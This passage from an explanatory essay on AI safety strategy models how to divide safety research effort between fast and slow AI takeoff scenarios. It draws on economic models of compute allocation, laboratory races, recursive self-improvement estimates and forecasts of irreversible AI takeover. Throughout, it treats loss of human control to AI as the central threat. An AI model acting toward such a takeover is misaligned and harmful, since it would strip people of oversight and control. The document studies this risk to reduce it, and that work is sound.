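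Limits on AI development raise the same problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes slowing development by law, partly by reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. If the limits start before AI has automated software engineering, they mostly delay that automation and lengthen the takeoff by less. Whether that helps depends on which stage is most dangerous. The project also warns that an international agreement could leave a large stock of computing power unused by capability research, and that takeoff could be very fast if the agreement then collapsed.

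### A model in which takeoff length depends on effort

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which develops stronger AI. The division determines how long takeoff lasts and affects the risk during it. The model has no separate fast and slow scenarios with fixed probabilities.

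Gan's takeoff begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It therefore starts somewhat earlier than the takeoff defined at the outset, and ends before AI is far beyond human ability. Catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control, and its hazard is the monthly rate at which it occurs if it has not happened yet:

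hazard = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S).

The term h is the monthly hazard of operating a system of a given ability, and k is the hazard of each step to a stronger system, however quickly the laboratory takes it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard of every later system. The total hazard over the whole takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

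In this model, a longer takeoff means the laboratory spends more months operating dangerous systems, but it also knows more about safety by the time it builds each one. Whether a slow takeoff is safer therefore depends on how effective safety research is.

Capability research speeds up with the square root of the computing power it uses, and the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. If capability research has a constant share of x per cent, takeoff lasts T months, where

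2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At a share of 50%, this gives 18 months. Halving the share to 25% gives 22.1 months. Takeoff would last 25.5 months if computing power did not grow, but a slower laboratory has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project. The project had supposed, "for the sake of example", that takeoff lasts a year and a half at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk, the chance would fall to around 40%. The project said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

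The 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39, which sets the overall size of the hazard. To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan assumed that the 40% results from a policy in which the laboratory stops capability research for the first 12 months and keeps 5% of its computing power on safety. To get from 75% to 40%, each month of this safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. After 12 months, 36% of the original hazard remains, an H of 0.49. Waiting adds another 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to 40%.

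Gan assumed the other inputs. At full speed, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Half of the hazard comes from running AI systems and half from moving to stronger ones, and three quarters of it falls in the last three months. Gan also assumed that the danger ends when takeoff does. Gan describes the results as consequences of these judgments, not as estimates. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output.

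### Where the computing power comes from

In the paper on allocation, Gan considers a regulator who wants more safety research but will let customers lose only about two months' worth of service during takeoff. If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers and the shares stay constant, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The probability falls to 51% if the regulator instead puts more than a third of all computing power into safety at the start and then gradually lowers the share. This works better because computing power is worth less to customers early on, when there is less of it and the systems are weaker, and because early knowledge reduces all the later hazard. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

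Takeoff still lasts 18 months in these cases because capability research keeps its 50% of computing power. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore comes from more safety work in a takeoff of the same length, which the allocation formula already covers. In the model, steering occurs only when computing power moves from capability research to safety.

When safety already gets 14.8% of the allocation, moving another percentage point to it from capability research lengthens takeoff by 0.11 months and reduces the hazard by 25% more than moving a point from customers would. The extra reduction comes from the delay and amounts to about 3 percentage points of catastrophe probability per month of delay at that allocation.

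Slowing capability research also makes customers wait longer for better systems and for the computing power that capability research will release when takeoff ends. If customers could use all of that computing power at once, Gan finds that the computing power for extra safety research should come entirely from customers at this budget. If they could use none of it, the best constant division cuts capability research to 40.7%. Takeoff then lasts 1.2 months longer, and the probability of catastrophe is 55% instead of 58%.

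With a service budget six times as large, and customers again unable to use the released computing power, slowing capability research matters much more. The best plan delays progress by up to five months and leaves a 14.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% if all the computing power comes from customers. With a budget this large, customers have so little computing power left that taking more does them a lot of harm. The rule of equal marginal value applies here too, with lengthening the takeoff as one of the regulator's options.

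The answer also depends on how a laboratory initially divides its computing power. If more than about 64% goes to capability research, taking a little away causes less delay, and safety research should draw on that share even if customers could use everything released later. Gan notes that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026. The rest includes free users and internal use as well as research, so the share for capability research could be above or below 64%.

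### Takeoffs of the same length

The missing term compares the chance of success in a slow takeoff with the chance in a fast one. Gan's results suggest that takeoff length doesn't predict either chance well. The table shows what happens if the laboratory stops capability research for the first year and then follows its original path twelve months late. All the figures use the fitted productivity of safety research.

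| Use of computing power | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed throughout | 18 months | 75% |
| First year: safety stays at 5% | 30 months | 40% |
| First year: safety also gets capability research's 50% | 30 months | 15% |
| First year: safety gets everything | 30 months | 9% |
| First year: safety gets everything, and later all that capability research does not need | 30 months | 2% |

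Gan fitted the model to the 40% figure. In the last plan, the laboratory's computing power quadruples during the first year, so repeating the research that once took half of it now takes an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

The four delayed takeoffs last equally long, but the chance of a good outcome ranges from 60% to 98%. A planner who groups them as "slow takeoff" has to guess what laboratories would do with the extra time. A slow takeoff, and the work of bringing one about, would be worth much less if laboratories spent that time serving customers than if they spent it on safety.

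The extra time can do harm. In the paper on risk ceilings, Gan examines a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power, gives safety 25%, and stretches takeoff to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer operating dangerous systems. With the 14.8% safety share from the allocation paper, Gan finds that delay becomes harmful when the productivity of safety research is below about 16% of its fitted value.

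The same caution applies to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's preference for a slow takeoff, which depends on the extra work being useful. A planner who thinks safety research can achieve almost nothing has little reason, on these grounds, to push for more time. The running example excludes that view, because its success function adds 25 points for every tenfold increase in effort.

The timing of the extra months also matters. The AI Futures Project thinks time late in takeoff is the most valuable, partly because smarter AI systems could then help with alignment. In Gan's main case, however, a pause is worth most at the very start, because knowledge gained early protects every later system. Pausing late means keeping a system that is already dangerous, and at the usual level of safety research, a pause does more harm than good after month 15.9.

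The two views come closer if Gan's assumptions about research change. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of what people learn at the beginning no longer applies by the end, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9.2, with capability research's computing power moved to safety. Starting then lowers the probability of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The disagreement is largely about near-sightedness, the problem that made Cotton-Barratt and Ord doubt the value of early work.

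### How competitors respond

These results assume one laboratory that follows the regulator's plan. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competitors to the same model. Each laboratory gains commercially by finishing early but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Three racing laboratories finish takeoff in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6%. The gap depends on how strongly the commercial prize rewards speed. Gan set this strength so that racing laboratories would choose to put 50% of their computing power into capability research.

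If only one company slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way. Persuading one company to hold back therefore achieves much less than helping to establish a rule for all of them, so the two projects need separate estimates of q.

In this model, safety research also changes the speed of takeoff. If it becomes 25% more productive and the laboratories keep the same pace, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But greater safety makes racing less dangerous for each laboratory, so the laboratories raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power. By the formula for takeoff length, this shortens takeoff to about 17 months. The probability of catastrophe then falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. A planner who accepts this result should reduce the estimated value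 of technical research by about that much before comparing it with work on a rule that binds every laboratory.

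## How far do the answers move when disputed inputs change?

In the running example, the planner should divide the 600 researcher-years only if the probability of a fast takeoff is between about 6% and 41%. Below that range everything should go to slow takeoff, and above it everything should go to fast takeoff. With logarithmic returns, total effort on fast takeoff should equal its probability times the 1,700 researcher-years that everyone will supply, so within the range each percentage point moves 17 researcher-years. If two people agree about everything else but one puts the probability at 10% and the other at 40%, the first would give fast takeoff 70 of the 600 researcher-years and the second would give it 580.

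The rate of diminishing returns, η, matters about as much as the probability of fast takeoff. If that probability is 25%, work on fast takeoff gets 70 researcher-years when η is 0.5, 325 when η is 1 and 522 when η is 2. It gets nothing when η is below about 0.4 (Open Philanthropy used 0.375 for GiveWell) and the whole budget when η is above about 3.1. The probabilities at which the planner stops dividing the budget also depend on η.

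| η | Fast takeoff's share of the 600 at 25% | It gets nothing if its probability is below | It gets everything if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 20% | 46% |
| 1 | 325 | 6% | 41% |
| 2 | 522 | 0.4% | 33% |

A planner who thinks fast takeoff is 15% likely would therefore give it 0, 155 or about 400 researcher-years, depending on which row is right.

Background effort in a slow takeoff has a similar influence. If other people supply 2,000 researcher-years there instead of 1,000, fast takeoff should get 575 of the 600, and if they supply 500, it should get 200. With the hundredfold gap that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined, it should get all 600. Background effort in a fast takeoff matters less because it is small compared with the budget. Halving it to 50 raises fast takeoff's allocation to 363, and doubling it to 200 lowers the allocation to 250. Varying the value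 of success over the range borrowed from Taylor and MacAskill, who doubted their own figures, moves the allocation only from 325 to 202.

### The spread of the 2015 estimates

People who have thought about these inputs disagree by large factors. Cotton-Barratt published the range of answers behind his medians. His colleagues' estimates of how likely AI was to arrive soon, relative to later, ranged from 0.17 to 1.7, even though they had discussed the question first. Their estimates of relevance ranged from 0.5 to 3, and of how much more work the later problem would receive, from 1.4 to 30.

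Multiplying the three lowest answers gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or 0.12, so work on early arrival would be worth about an eighth as much as work on later arrival. Multiplying the three highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30, or 153. These products combine the extremes of guesses that were collected separately, and they don't form a confidence interval. Cotton-Barratt did not report which answers came from the same person, so perhaps nobody gave all three of the lowest answers or all three of the highest.

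Changing one ratio at a time while leaving the others at their medians is more informative. With all the ratios at their medians, the result was 3.3 in favour of early arrival.

| Ratio | Range of answers | Value of soon work relative to later work |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 25.5 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| Total work, later to soon | 1.4 to 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 |

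Only the estimate of other people's future work can reverse the conclusion by itself. With the probability ratio at its median, 19 of the 25 possible pairings of the other two ratios favour early arrival. This count treats five people's guesses as equally good, so it is not a probability.

In the growth model, where work attracts more work, the most extreme combinations of inputs give 0.17 and 17. The median favours later arrival, but two of the five answers about how much work people had already done would reverse that. People disagree about which of the two models to use as well as about the inputs.

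### How likely is a fast takeoff?

The 2015 estimates are about arrival dates, but a planner who divides effort by takeoff speed needs the probability that takeoff will last days to months. Recent work mostly estimates something close to this, usually whether AI can speed up its own development.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, studied what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a mathematical extreme in which AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Acceleration sustains itself in their model if

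return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

The return to research is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Increasing algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. The middle factor, which is the gain in AI research productivity from each extra index point, therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

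Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 index points since February 2025, so a fourfold increase works out to 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their productivity gain, but that the gain per point is rising.

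This conclusion is also sensitive to its inputs. One estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4% per point, which is below the threshold under either estimate of algorithmic improvement.

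Cunningham and colleagues give no probability for self-sustaining acceleration. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise argues that current tests measure parts of the feedback loop but don't identify how much a better AI researcher speeds up later development.

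*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate more closely related to takeoff speed. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. It focuses on the software loop, the fastest of the three loops that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish.

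Their model describes the growth of software quality, A, as

growth of A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality, A, in effect doubles the number of researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Progress then speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1.

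Chan and colleagues take their values from historical data on three areas of AI research, where the central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of them extend below 1, so progress in those areas might fade rather than accelerate. At the average values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else slows progress, AI progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. With β at its average value, the same formula gives about 31 months if r is 1.2 and about 9 months if r is 1.9.

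Estimates of r from historical data could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from larger computers, which would make r too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training runs, which can take three months or more, would limit progress. They say preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible, but don't say how likely it is.

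Their central case of seventeen months fits neither scenario in the running example, because it is longer than days to months and shorter than years to decades. The AI Futures Project supposed almost the same length, a year and a half, for a full-speed takeoff. Someone who expects a takeoff of this length may put the probability of a fast takeoff above 41% if they count it as fast, or below 6% if they count it as slow.

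Adding a third scenario avoids that choice. In an invented example, a takeoff of days to months is 10% likely and will have 100 researcher-years of background effort, one of about a year and a half is 40% likely and will have 200, and a longer one is 50% likely and will have 1,000. With logarithmic returns, the best split of the 600 researcher-years is 80 for the shortest takeoff, 520 for the middle one and none for the longest.

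Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a reason to doubt the shortest takeoffs in particular. The paper points out that many models treat any growth faster than exponential as growth towards infinity at a fixed date. In those models, the growing quantity, A, grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself, and any power above 1 produces such a date. But if A grows at the rate A × log(A), for example, it rises faster than any exponential and is still finite at every date.

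The speed of takeoff depends on the generation time, which is how long AI takes to build a better AI. If every generation takes three months, there can be only four in a year, however large each improvement is. For growth to approach infinity at a fixed date, the generation time must fall rapidly towards zero, and Toby Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when it can fall no further. A six-week takeoff would therefore need much quicker generations than today's training runs allow, or very large gains from improving existing models without retraining them. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that AI improving itself would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible. He thought that writing code might not be what limits progress, since researchers also have to choose experiments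 and invent new concepts.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites philosophers and computer scientists who think arguments for a sudden takeoff assume accelerating growth without enough support, or who doubt that AI can keep improving itself.

Some sources do give numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a panel that METR asked in August 2025 whether the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. They also cite a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The next table lists these with estimates from the AI Futures Project and from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill. The last column shows how many researcher-years fast takeoff would get in the running example if the planner used each figure as the probability of fast takeoff.

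| Source | What the figure describes | Figure | Fast takeoff's share of the 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR panel, superforecasters | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 8% | 36 |
| AI Futures Project | Simulations in which each doubling of research speed takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the last | 17% | 189 |
| METR panel, AI experts | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% | 240 |
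| Davidson and colleagues | The software loop is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself | About 50% | 600 |
| Clark | By the end of 2028, AI could build its own successor without help | 60% | 600 |

None of these events is a fast takeoff. Clark's forecast is about automating research, and progress might still fade after that. The METR panel considered only the years to 2029, so a fast takeoff in 2035 would fall outside its forecast. A threefold acceleration alone also would not produce AI far beyond human ability within months. Planners could reasonably start from different figures and adjust them by different amounts, and their estimates could differ enough to justify spending almost none of the budget on fast takeoff or all of it.

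The figures from 2025 also predate much of the evidence. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These changes make full automation of AI research look closer, but they are weaker evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards. GPT-6, released in September 2026, still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

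More evidence may not lead people to agree. Sarma and colleagues found that differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AI forecasts. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Averages and correlations

A planner who is unsure of the probability of a fast takeoff can use its average, because the overall chance of success is a linear function of that probability. If they think it is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, they should act as though it were 25%, unless they expect to find out which is right before spending the money.

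If background effort b (the work other people will do) is uncertain, the planner should average 1/b rather than b, as Cotton-Barratt pointed out. Suppose other people will supply either 100 or 1,000 researcher-years, with even odds. The average is 550, and 1/550 is 0.0018. But the average of 1/100 and 1/1,000 is 0.0055, so a planner who uses the average effort undervalues the first researcher-year by a factor of three. The error shrinks as the planner adds effort. After 300 researcher-years, total effort is either 400 or 1,300, and using the average undervalues the next researcher-year by a factor of only about 1.4.

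Planning around the average background effort can still change the split considerably. If slow takeoff is equally likely to bring 100 or 1,900 researcher-years of background effort, as in the earlier example, the best split gives fast takeoff about 182 researcher-years, instead of the 325 that the average implies. A planner who kept to 325 would lower the overall chance of success by about half a percentage point.

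This correction can also go wrong if the inputs are correlated. If background effort is low in a slow takeoff, companies and governments have failed to respond to the danger, and the rest of the transition might also go badly. Suppose success is worth 0.5 in the version with 100 researcher-years and 1.5 in the version with 1,900, so its average value is still 1. The gain from the first researcher-year is proportional to v/b, the value of success divided by background effort, which averages 0.0029 across the two versions. Multiplying the average value by the average of 1/b would give 0.0053, nearly twice as much.

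That difference reverses the decision. If value and background effort were independent, the first researcher-year would be worth 1.6 times as much in slow takeoff as in fast. With the correlation, it is worth 1.15 times as much in fast takeoff as in slow. The correlation could also run the other way, because a lack of response might leave more at stake for each person still working on the problem. Exchanging the values 1.5 and 0.5 to reflect this would make the first researcher-year worth 2.3 times as much in slow takeoff as in fast.

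Planners can avoid both errors by listing complete cases, each with its own probability, background effort and value, and averaging the gain over the cases. Changing one input at a time, as in the table of 2015 estimates, can also mislead, because someone who expects AI to arrive soon may also expect a fast takeoff and little background effort, and would then change several inputs together.

### What a wrong split costs

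The best split changes a lot with the disputed inputs, but the loss from using the wrong one is often small. Marginal values are equal at the best split, so the loss is near zero for small errors and grows roughly with the square of the error. Giving fast takeoff 100 researcher-years too many lowers the chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, and giving it 200 too many lowers it by 0.34.

The next table changes one input of the running example at a time and compares three plans. One keeps the original split of 325 to 275, and the other two each put everything into a single scenario. Each loss is a share of the gain from the best split for the changed input.

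| Changed input | Best split (fast / slow) | Loss from 325 / 275 | Loss from all fast | Loss from all slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 325 / 275 | 0% | 11% | 35% |
| Fast takeoff is 8% likely | 36 / 564 | 22% | 64% | 1% |
| Fast takeoff is 50% likely | 600 / 0 | 13% | 0% | 76% |
| η is 0.5 | 70 / 530 | 10% | 36% | 2% |
| η is 2 | 522 / 78 | 4% | under 1% | 87% |
| Slow background effort is 500 | 200 / 400 | 4% | 32% | 17% |
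| Slow background effort is 10,000 | 600 / 0 | 21% | 0% | 91% |
| Success is worth 1.54 times as much after a slow takeoff | 202 / 398 | 3% | 27% | 18% |

The original split never loses more than about a fifth of the possible gain. Putting everything into fast takeoff loses almost two thirds if fast takeoff is only 8% likely, and putting everything into slow takeoff loses about nine tenths if slow takeoff will attract 10,000 researcher-years from others. Concentrating on slow takeoff loses more because the planner's 600 researcher-years multiply total effort by seven in a fast takeoff but by only 1.6 in a slow one.

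A middle split is therefore a reasonable choice for a planner with 600 researcher-years who distrusts every input. This holds even for a risk-neutral planner, because the split has a higher expected gain than either extreme once the planner averages over enough of these cases. However, the argument assumes diminishing returns. If the success function is S-shaped and the budget is too small to solve both problems, a middle split can be the worst choice.

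### Which input to research first

Learning more about an input is useful only if the answer could change the split. Suppose good research would lead an informed planner to put the probability of fast takeoff at either 5% or 45%, with each result equally likely. Learning the result before committing the 600 researcher-years would raise the expected gain from 5.9 to 7.2 percentage points, about as much as adding 210 researcher-years would. If the possible results were 15% and 35%, the research would be worth only about 47 researcher-years.

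Knowing whether the probability is 5% or 45% would add about 1.3 points, while knowing whether a slow takeoff will bring 100 or 1,900 researcher-years of background effort would add about 0.6.

For a planner with a budget this large, the probability of a fast takeoff is therefore probably the best input to research. Current estimates span almost the whole range in which it matters, and AI companies already hold some of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Chan and colleagues want governments to require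 standard reports on such measures. More data would narrow the estimates of acceleration, but would not show whether governments would let a fast takeoff continue.

The order is different for a person with only a year or two of work to give, who needs to know only which scenario the next researcher-year should go to. Fast takeoff is the better choice if its probability is above 24% when η is 0.5, and this threshold falls to 9% when η is 1 and 1% when η is 2. Most of the figures in the table of forecasts are above 9%, and several are below 24%, so the answer often depends on η. Nobody has measured η for AI safety research. A version of the same survey that asked managers of safety teams how much more they would achieve with twice as many people would give a first estimate.

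Background effort also deserves some research. It was the only input in the 2015 estimates that could reverse the result by itself. Cotton-Barratt thought people might easily narrow their estimates by sharing their reasons, since hardly anyone had studied these quantities. Counting how many people now work on each scenario would be a start, but a planner also has to forecast how many more would join once a slow takeoff was under way.

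A related input, the productivity of safety research, matters most to regulators. In Gan's model, a regulator wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development, and must choose a rule before knowing how productive safety research is. If productivity is below 57% of Gan's fitted value, no rule can meet both limits. If the regulator can be sure only that productivity is at least about 69% of the fitted value, one rule that meets both limits costs customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knows that productivity equals the fitted value, the cheapest such rule costs 4.1%. On these figures, which rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, better evidence about productivity would cut the cost to customers by roughly two thirds.
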